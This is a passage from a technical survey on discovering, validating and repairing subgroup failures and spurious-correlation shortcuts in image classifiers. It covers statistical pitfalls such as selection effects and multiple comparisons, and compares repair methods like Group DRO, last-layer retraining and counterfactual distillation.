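The search's reliance on predictions also casts doubt on one of the study's recommendations. In a subgroup associated with heavy men, the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a specialist. However, the classifier found 48% of the enlarged hearts among men overall and 47% among morbidly obese patients, compared with 47% among all patients. The subgroup's figure was probably so low because the search had moved heavy men with a positive prediction into other subgroups.

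A more informative subgroup, with 76% accuracy, included many X-rays that showed a pacemaker, and the classifier tended to give them high scores for an enlarged heart. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images, they again found a pacemaker subgroup, this time with 73% accuracy. People with pacemakers have heart trouble, so the device is a plausible shortcut. As a test, they retrained the classifier to do better on the 76% subgroup. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the disease, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim to have established a cause.

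The 15 subgroups were most strongly linked to how staff had taken the X-ray, such as from the front or the side. Other subgroups remain unexplained. Two of these had similar records, but the classifier found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Subtler differences between scanners may not form subgroups at all. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that networks learn during training to ignore such differences, so clustering their embeddings can miss failures that the differences cause.

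### Common differences and harmful ones in ImageNet

When a classifier fails on a photograph, people often blame an odd pose or an unfamiliar background. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, checked this on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors made it different. The researchers then used the annotators' written explanations to choose one main factor for each image. For each factor, they calculated an error ratio:

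$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all images}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model errs twice as often on images with that factor as it does overall.

Annotators marked a different pose in 80% of the images and a different background in 71%, but models generally did well on these images. Annotators marked an unusual texture, such as that of a shorn sheep, in under 2%, and an object blocked by another (occlusion) in 0.4%. For a vision transformer with an accuracy of 84%, the error ratio was between 2.0 and 2.1 for texture, occlusion and unusual subcategories, such as a rare breed. The pattern was much the same across 2,200 models.

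The factors that raise the error rate most account for few of the errors. Texture, subcategory and blocking by another object were the main factor in only about 2% of the images, so at twice the usual error rate they account for about 4% of the mistakes.

The low ratio for background is consistent with the evidence that models use backgrounds as shortcuts. The label means only that the background differs from those in three typical images. A duck on a different lake would get it, and so would a duck in a forest, but only the forest would suggest the wrong class. The ratio averages both cases, so it can be low even if models often fail on images like the forest one.

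These results show association but do not establish cause. The typical images were the ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, so every factor measures a difference from images that networks already classify easily. ImageNet's labels are also less accurate for images with the factors that are linked to more model errors, so some apparent mistakes may be correct answers. A training experiment came closer to a causal test by blurring the training images to remove fine texture. This made ResNet-50 networks more robust to unusual texture, but it also helped with subcategories and made unusual poses more harmful, so the effect was not specific to texture.

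### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) used the same 16 factors to study an accuracy gap that earlier researchers had found in Dollar Street. This collection has about 38,000 photographs of household objects from 54 countries and includes each household's income. CLIP's top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct label was among its five best guesses, was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes. Other types of network had similar gaps.

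The obvious possible causes were poor photographs, rare training classes and local differences in naming. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy, and the number of training images per class had only a weak one. To test for naming differences, the researchers showed people from several countries 2,476 photographs whose labels an annotator had disputed. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere.

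This makes regional naming an unlikely explanation, but some of the labels are themselves disputed. Nearly half of the judgements on the disputed photographs rejected the label, and refrigerators, toothbrushes and sofas were among the classes with the most disagreement. A household without a refrigerator may have photographed whatever it uses to store food. If such photographs are more common in poorer homes, some of the answers counted as CLIP's errors there are on photographs with disputed labels. Comparing the share of disputed labels at each income level would test this.

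Texture was the factor that differed most between income groups. Annotators marked it in 10.2% of the low-income photographs and 2.0% of the high-income ones. CLIP's errors were most strongly associated with texture, occlusion and dark lighting in low-income homes, and with small objects in high-income homes. The causes also varied by object, and the link between texture and errors was especially strong for sofas in Africa.

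However, texture cannot explain most of the income gap. Even if CLIP had misclassified every low-income photograph that annotators marked for texture, those photographs would account for only about 10 percentage points of error, less than half of the gap.

Gustafson and colleagues tested the texture explanation with a ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture. Its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0% on all photographs, and from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income photographs marked for texture. The larger gain where texture was unusual would be expected if texture caused some of the errors. But there were at most about 400 low-income photographs marked for texture, so the gain amounts to 16 images or fewer. They did not report the gain on high-income photographs marked for texture, which would show whether the gap had narrowed.

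Income is also hard to separate from place, because more than half of the low-income photographs come from Africa and none from Europe. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) partly avoided this problem by looking only at the 2,221 photographs from India. The accuracy of six recognition systems still rose with income there, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the gap. Both Dollar Street studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their figures do not measure the gap in current models.

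## How far can a discovered subgroup be trusted?

A discovered subgroup is a set of images on which the model has already done badly. To act on it, a developer has to describe what the images share, then assume that the model will also do badly on other images that fit the description. Benchmarks with planted failures do not test this assumption, because they only compare the images a method returns with the images the researchers chose.

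### What people conclude from the images

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested the assumption with 15 computer science students who had either taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision or worked in the field. They trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and studied its failures on aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each of these five kinds of object, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four subgroups on which the network often missed the object. As a baseline, the researchers drew random samples from all the images where the network had missed that object. Three students described each of the resulting 60 sets of images.

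The students saw 20 images from a set, with the network's failures outlined in red, and wrote one description that fitted as many of them as possible. To check a description such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of giraffes by how well they matched it. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. The description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 images CLIP ranked as the best matches for "a photo of a giraffe". Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images for this check.

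| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on its subgroups were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant. Domino, PlaneSpot and random errors ranked in the same order when the researchers changed how they gathered and compared the images, although Domino's share of correct descriptions ranged from 53% to 89%.

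The check may have favoured Domino, because Domino used CLIP's embeddings to form its subgroups and the check used them to rank images. Both steps also used the same test images, so some of the failures that a student had just described could have been counted as evidence for the description. This overlap could have raised the scores of all three sources, but probably Domino's most.

The three students often described the same subgroup differently. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the subgroups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all different for 30%.

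### Why a coherent subgroup can mislead

In this study, descriptions that fit more of a subgroup's images were not clearly more likely to be correct, though one would expect them to be. The correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was 0.06. Among descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms' subgroups. About 85 descriptions are too few to rule out a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

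Johnson and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way discovery methods choose images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people, or 180 out of 200. A method that looks for high error can return only the 20 failures. Anyone who sees these may conclude that the model misclassifies every photograph of zebras with people.

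The description "zebras with people" fits all 20 returned images, so the subgroup is perfectly coherent. Coherence is only the share of returned images that fit the description. For the description to be correct, the model must also fail often across all images that fit it. The 180 successes missing from the subgroup lower that failure rate but don't change the coherence.

Methods differ in how strongly they select for failures. Johnson and colleagues ran Domino with a high error weight of 10, and CB-SLICE keeps only the errors. Whatever the method, the developer should recalculate accuracy on every image that fits the description, including those the method left out.

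### What makes discovery fail in controlled tests

Plumb and colleagues, who developed PlaneSpot, wanted to know when discovery methods miss real failures. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to decide whether each picture contained a square. They planted failing subgroups, such as pictures with both a square and a striped circle, by mislabelling those pictures in the training data. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted subgroups and almost always wrong inside them.

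They tested four methods on 100 such set-ups, each with one to three planted subgroups. One of the methods, Barlow, uses a decision tree to separate failures from successes. A result counted towards a subgroup if at least 80% of the images in the result belonged to that subgroup. A method found the subgroup if the results that counted together covered at least 80% of the subgroup's images. They then planted failures in networks trained on COCO photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

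| Method | Planted subgroups found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Planted subgroups found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method found fewer than half of the planted subgroups in real photographs. All the methods did worse when a network had several failing subgroups instead of one, and they often merged two subgroups into a single result. Anyone who writes one description for a merged result will get at least one of the failures wrong. Most earlier tests planted only one failure per model, so they probably made discovery look easier than it is.

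Every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding subgroups defined by more features. All four methods had trouble when the failure depended on where the square was in the picture. Two settings of Spotlight performed almost equally well on average but differed in whether they found broad or narrow subgroups. A developer who doesn't know the true failures has no obvious way to choose between the two settings.

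The low false discovery rates are weak evidence about real models. These networks made hardly any errors outside the planted subgroups, so the methods had few other errors to group together. A real model makes errors throughout its data, which makes the zebra problem possible. Plumb and colleagues could not measure false discoveries on COCO, because a network trained on real photographs may have failing subgroups that nobody planted.

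### Failures that arise by chance

A search over named attributes avoids the zebra problem, because every zebra photographed with a person belongs to the subgroup whether or not the model gets it right. But a search over many subgroups will find some on which the model did badly by chance.

Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of image, and that the test set contains 40 such images. On average it will get 32 right. The probability that it gets 26 or fewer right, which is an accuracy of 65% or lower, is

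$$P(X \le 26) = \sum_{k=0}^{26} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{40-k} \approx 0.0194$$

This probability is only about 2%, so a developer who had tested only this subgroup would have fair evidence of a problem. But if the developer searches 1,000 subgroups of this size and the model's true accuracy is 80% on all of them, about 1,000 × 0.0194 ≈ 19 will still score 65% or lower. The search should therefore be expected to list about 19 failing subgroups even when the model has none. Because many subgroups share images, the false alarms will also tend to cluster around related descriptions, which can make them look like a consistent pattern.

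Smaller subgroups produce many more false alarms. With ten images per subgroup, the minimum for HiBug2, the model would get 6 or fewer right by chance in around 121 of every 1,000 subgroups.

The calculation does not apply to methods that use the model's errors to decide which images belong to a subgroup, because selecting images this way can itself produce a low score.

### Testing on fresh images

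The simplest remedy is to test each suspected subgroup on images not used in the search. If the 19 false alarms are each tested on 40 fresh images, each still has a 0.0194 chance of scoring 65% or lower again, so on average about 0.4 of them will. The fresh sample must also be large enough to confirm real failures. A subgroup with a true accuracy of 65% has only a 56% chance of scoring 65% or lower on 40 new images. With 200 images, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is enough to tell 65% from 80%.

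To test a subgroup on fresh images, the developer must decide which images belong to it without looking at the model's errors. The developer can do this with a written description or a fixed attribute label. Domino clusters images by the model's predictions as well as by appearance, so the developer would have to assign new images to its clusters by appearance alone.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a subgroup difference can shrink on new data. They studied a language model's answers to questions about documents, but the statistical problem is the same. Questions with a high density of named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than other questions in the data used for the search, but only 5 points lower in held-out data.

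### Correcting for the number of comparisons

If there are too few images to set any aside, the developer can instead require stronger evidence for each subgroup. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm among 1,000 subgroups below 5%, the developer should flag a subgroup only if the probability of a result at least that bad arising by chance is below 0.00005. In the example, this means the model can get at most 20 of the 40 images right. This threshold removes nearly all the false alarms, but a subgroup with a true accuracy of 65% would be flagged only about 4% of the time.

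The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported subgroups instead of trying to prevent them all. It ranks the *L* subgroups by their *p*-values, the probabilities of doing at least this badly by chance. It then finds the largest rank *r* for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and reports the first *r* subgroups, where *q* is the acceptable share of false alarms. With *q* at 10% and 1,000 subgroups, a *p*-value of 0.0194 passes only if at least 194 subgroups have *p*-values that low. Chance would account for about 19 of them, which is a tenth of the list.

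Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods of this kind for checking models on many groups of people. They applied one to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and tested 58 combinations of race, gender and age. The method flags groups whose false positive rate is more than 5 percentage points above average, while keeping the expected share of wrong flags at 10%. To certify that a model works adequately, they use a stricter guarantee that covers all groups at once, because wrongly declaring a model fair does more harm than wrongly flagging a group. Both guarantees require data that the model did not train on and become exact only in large samples.

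*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combine Benjamini–Hochberg with other statistical tests. The second evaluates this on groups that do not overlap, a simpler case than the overlapping subgroups an attribute search returns.

Repantis and colleagues tried a different correction. They shuffled each property's labels among the examples to create decoys with no real link to the errors, and kept only properties whose error gap stood out from the decoys' gaps. Those properties then had to show a gap of at least 10 points in held-out data. When they removed every real pattern from one dataset, this procedure still reported a false one 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same check. Using more decoys reduced the rate, but the method showed no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg.

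Their work also shows that a developer with a small test set may be unable to confirm a serious failure or rule it out. On two public benchmarks with overall error rates of 44% and 51%, SliceLine found groups with error rates of up to 57% and 93%, respectively, but no property passed the checks. Those groups may still be real failures. In simulations with 75 or 80 examples for the search and as many for the check, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time.

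### Gathering new images to fit the description

Collecting new photographs of the subgroup, such as zebras with people, is the most direct test of the claim a developer wants to act on. It addresses both chance and the selection of failures, as long as whoever gathers the images doesn't know which ones the model gets wrong. It also exposes vague descriptions. Johnson and colleagues point out that people may disagree about which stop signs are "far away from the camera".

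The way a developer gathers images can still bias the result. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures highest. Johnson and colleagues' network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP matched best to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images, so they compared the images for each description with another sample chosen by CLIP rather than with the whole class. In a small trial with five descriptions, they changed the ranking to favour images that matched the full description better than they matched the object's name alone. The network's accuracy on the matching images was 30% with this ranking and 47% with the ordinary one. A developer should therefore gather the comparison images in the same way as the images that fit the description, and preferably take both at random from a new collection.

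### Failures that averages hide

The opposite mistake is to trust a model because its average accuracy is high, even when it is measured on images from a new source. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too. Some researchers infer from this that spurious correlations rarely do much harm in practice, since a model that relied on them should do better on familiar data and worse elsewhere.

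Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the overall pattern conceals large subsets on which the better models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of different models on the same familiar data. It records whether each model *i* classifies each new image *j* correctly (*Z<sub>ij</sub>* = 1) or not (*Z<sub>ij</sub>* = 0). Every image gets a weight *s<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1, so a model's accuracy on the selected images is

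$$a_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

OODSelect then looks for the weights that make this accuracy fall as ordinary accuracy rises:

$$\min_{s}\; \operatorname{corr}\big(a^{\text{familiar}},\, a(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The second term keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size *S*. Before computing the correlation, the method transforms the accuracies to spread out values near 0% and 100%.

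The researchers applied OODSelect to one collection of online comments and to the six sets of images below. VLCS contains everyday photographs, Terra Incognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras, and PACS contains several styles of picture, with sketches as the new source. On the full sets, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar and new sources was between 0.80 and 0.99. For each set of images, the table shows the largest subset with a reported correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The last column gives the ordinary correlation for an equal number of the images that the models most often got wrong.

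| New images | Full set | Selected subset | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correlation on the hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tissue samples, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
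| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Removing a few well-chosen images can reverse a comparison between two models, so a large subset that does this is less remarkable than it seems. This applies to the most striking example, the X-ray subset, which contains 77% of the images. Suppose that model A gets 80 of 100 images right and model B gets 70. Both are right on 60, only A is right on 20, only B is right on 10, and both are wrong on the other 10. Removing 15 of the images that only A gets right leaves A with 65 out of 85 and B with 70. The worse model now wins on 85% of the test set, although the remaining images need not have anything in common.

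Selection alone explains less of the result when a study has many models. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and calculated the correlations on the last 20%. If the subset had only fitted quirks of the first group, the correlation in the last group should not have been negative. The negative correlation also held, though more weakly, when the two groups had different types of network. Better models therefore do tend to fail on these images.

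Better models may do worse on a discovered subset for reasons other than a spurious correlation. Wrong labels would have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. To rule out label noise and general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the images that models misclassified most often. This comparison is uninformative for small subsets, because the correlation has to be near zero when almost every model fails on every image. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, the hardest images also gave a negative correlation at the subset sizes in the table, so difficulty may explain part of the result there.

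Better evidence against wrong labels comes from models that match images to text and were not trained on the familiar data for these tasks. Among these models, those with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on the selected images, with correlations of at least 0.62. If the labels were wrong, the better models should have scored lower on those images here too. The result is consistent with a shortcut learned from the familiar data, although the researchers caution that these models may have seen the test images during training.

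The rank correlations weaken the case for two of the six sets, PACS and hospital 5. They are positive there, which suggests that a minority of models produced the negative correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but their detailed results support this claim better for the other four sets.

They also call the subsets semantically coherent, but the evidence for this is weak. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set. This difference is statistically significant but too small for anyone to recognise the subset by it. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, which is not surprising because the same procedure selected them from the same images. For the photographs, language models proposed descriptions such as "extreme weather conditions" and,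 for VLCS, "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers found these descriptions inconsistent and note that some cues may be impossible to put into words.

They held out models but describe no similar split of the images. A stronger test would select a subset from half of the new images, describe it, and check whether better models also do worse on images in the other half that fit the description.

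## Does removing the suspected cause remove the failure?

If a model fails on a subgroup because it relies on a shortcut, removing that reliance should raise its accuracy there, so a repair can test the diagnosis. For example, the matching results from the CARLA simulator predict that extra training images would help with pedestrian figure 23 but do little for figure 9.

The simplest test is to remove the suspected cue from the test images without changing the model. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

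| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception could recognise the birds once the background was gone. This is strong evidence that the background caused most of its errors, because the network did not change. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped them recognise birds.

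### Three ways to repair a model

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains a model on whichever subgroup it currently handles worst. It replaces the average loss with the largest subgroup loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, keeps a weight for each subgroup, raises it when the loss there is high, and scales the training updates by it. It requires a group label for every training image, and it fails if the network can memorise the images, because the loss is then close to zero on every subgroup. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% under both Group DRO and ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevents memorisation, it was 86.7% under Group DRO and 37.8% under ordinary training. Anyone who had stopped after the first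 attempt might have wrongly concluded that the link between gender and hair colour was not causing the failure.

Last-layer retraining keeps the network's embeddings and replaces the final layer, which turns an embedding into a class. The new layer is trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from every subgroup. This works if the network already represents the object well but gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each. However, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that a model can improve on its worst subgroup this way and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

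Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactual examples for the whole dataset, adds them to the training set and retrains the model. Counterfactual examples are images edited just enough to change the model's answer. If a model that recognises smiles relies on a watermark, an image generator may change the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder and leaving the mouth alone. A teacher, normally a human expert, sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the edited image keeps its original label. Unlike the other two methods, CFKD needs no group labels and can create images that break the misleading pattern even when the training data contain none.

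### Five repairs with very few exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender compared these methods in their reproducibility study of April 2026. They used five datasets:

- Squares: artificial images of a small square, whose brightness determines the class. The brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- CelebA Smiling: portraits with an added watermark, whose opacity is the shortcut.
- CelebA Blond: portraits in which gender is the shortcut for hair colour.
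- Camelyon17: tissue samples with or without cancer, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is the shortcut for maturity.

For all but Follicles, they drew two sets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric set, 98% of each class had the cue value typical of that class. In the asymmetric set, one class was skewed this way and the other was split evenly. The smallest subgroups had eight training images and two validation images.

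They also tested two methods that estimate the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes each image's variation along this direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The table shows the study's main measure, the average of the four subgroup accuracies. Where there are two figures, the first comes from true group labels and the second from labels made with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps.

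| Dataset | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
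| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine sets, including three of the four that the table omits because SpRAy produced no usable labels for them. But CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, a second network used in place of a human expert, was trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

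Last-layer retraining did much worse here than in the original experiments, and the study suggests that the retraining images were the reason. To keep the comparison fair, Delzer and Bender used images that the network had already seen. On most datasets, the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The method gained 10 points on Follicles, where each subgroup had 93 images and the network had not memorised them.

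SpRAy's labels usually made the repairs less effective. Averaged over the five sets in the table, the gain fell from 5.9 points to 2.0 for last-layer retraining and from 15.4 to 12.1 for RR-ClArC. The labels were almost perfect on Squares but poor elsewhere. In the symmetric Smiling set, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling people to the subgroup with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so even these labels depended on the researchers drawing the clusters by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for.

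Some of SpRAy's apparent mistakes may reflect other cues that the networks relied on. On Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and on CelebA Blond, it grouped them by background colour. There were no labels for these cues, so this could not be checked.

A single failed repair is weak evidence that the suspected cause is harmless. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 set, CFKD and RR-ClArC brought no improvement, but the other three methods gained about 6 points with true labels, and Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%. A team that had tried only CFKD might have concluded that the hospital's colouring didn't matter.

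### Choosing a model with two images

Most repairs have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and developers choose the ones that do best on the validation set. If a subgroup has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and changing the result on one of them moves the average of four subgroups by 12.5 points.

A version that recognises only 40% of the subgroup will get both images right with probability 0.4², or 16%. If a developer tries 100 such versions and their errors are independent, about 16 will get both right. A version with 80% accuracy will get at least one image wrong 36% of the time, so the developer may choose one of those 16 instead.

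Delzer and Bender saw this happen on the asymmetric Blond set, where P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when applied at the first layer but best on the test images when applied at the sixth. The problem was worst for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. Group DRO has few and gave steadier results. Wrong group labels make the choice even less reliable. With SpRAy's labels on symmetric Smiling, one version of RR-ClArC did nearly as well on the test set as the best version with true labels, but a much worse one scored best on the validation images.

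### Flagging the exceptions by blurring

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) proposes a repair that needs no group labels, even for validation. Once the network has finished training, the method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. Kumar argues that the network handles most images with one shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions on them fragile.

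On Waterbirds, blurring flagged about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds and 6% of the others. Because the others are much more common, only 169 of the 462 flagged images showed birds on unusual backgrounds. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network with all four sets equally represented.

| Test subgroup | Ordinary training | Rebalanced with flags | Rebalanced with true labels |
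|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Rebalancing the training data with the flags raised worst-group accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 28.5 when using true labels. But accuracy on landbirds on water rose only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 with true labels. One reason is that the flags only partly balance the backgrounds. Judging by the flagging rates, about 18% of landbirds in the rebalanced data are on water and 26% of waterbirds are on land, up from 5% for each.

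Rebalancing also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, which by itself should make the network predict "waterbird" more often. This may explain some of the gain for waterbirds on land, but it can't explain all of it. More "waterbird" predictions should have lowered accuracy on landbirds on water, but that accuracy rose slightly. A run that balanced only the two classes would separate the effects.

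The blur may also work for a different reason than Kumar gives. It removes the fine detail of the bird but keeps the colours of the background, so the network may rely on the background instead. In that case, the method would do badly with a shortcut that blurring destroys, such as a small copyright tag. Kumar tested one dataset with one training run and did not vary the amount of blur.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

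Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images may contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a city car or a country car against a background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The table shows how many points accuracy falls below the network's average when one or both cues are misleading.

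| Repair | Cue with labels | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

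When Group DRO had labels only for the background, the network relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. This makes sense because the object still predicted the label 95% of the time. A developer who knew only about the background would have seen a clear success. They would have been right that the background was causing errors, but the repaired network would fail on images that the original had handled better.

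Methods that infer the exceptions can have the same problem. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the images the first network got wrong, which it treats as the exceptions. On the UrbanCars data, the length of the first round affected which shortcut the method appeared to reduce. After one pass through the data, the network's answers mostly followed the background, so the method reduced reliance on the background and slightly increased reliance on the object. After two passes, the answers followed both cues about equally, and the method had the opposite effect.

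The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Training against texture shortcuts seemed to increase reliance on the watermark, since the carton gain rose from 30 points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so those six points amount to three pictures.

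### Small objects on the wrong background

The background may also do more harm when the object is small. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this in *Corner Cases* with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and filled the holes. They then pasted each object onto its own background or one from another picture, at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner.

For centred objects covering a quarter of the image, changing the background lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.4% to 55.9%. For objects covering a sixteenth, it lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 11.8%, and to 6.8% if the object was also in the corner. The background alone therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, because its effect depends on the object's size. The model was also less accurate on small objects when they appeared on their own backgrounds, where the context should have helped.

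The next table shows the results of the repair. The easy images have objects of the two larger sizes on their own backgrounds, and the hard images have objects of the two smaller sizes on other backgrounds.

| Training | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 65.4% | 16.5% |
| Further training, mostly on easy images | 74.8% | 57.6% |
| The same, then last-layer retraining | 72.5% | 59.8% |
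| Further training, all combinations equally common | 75.1% | 62.2% |

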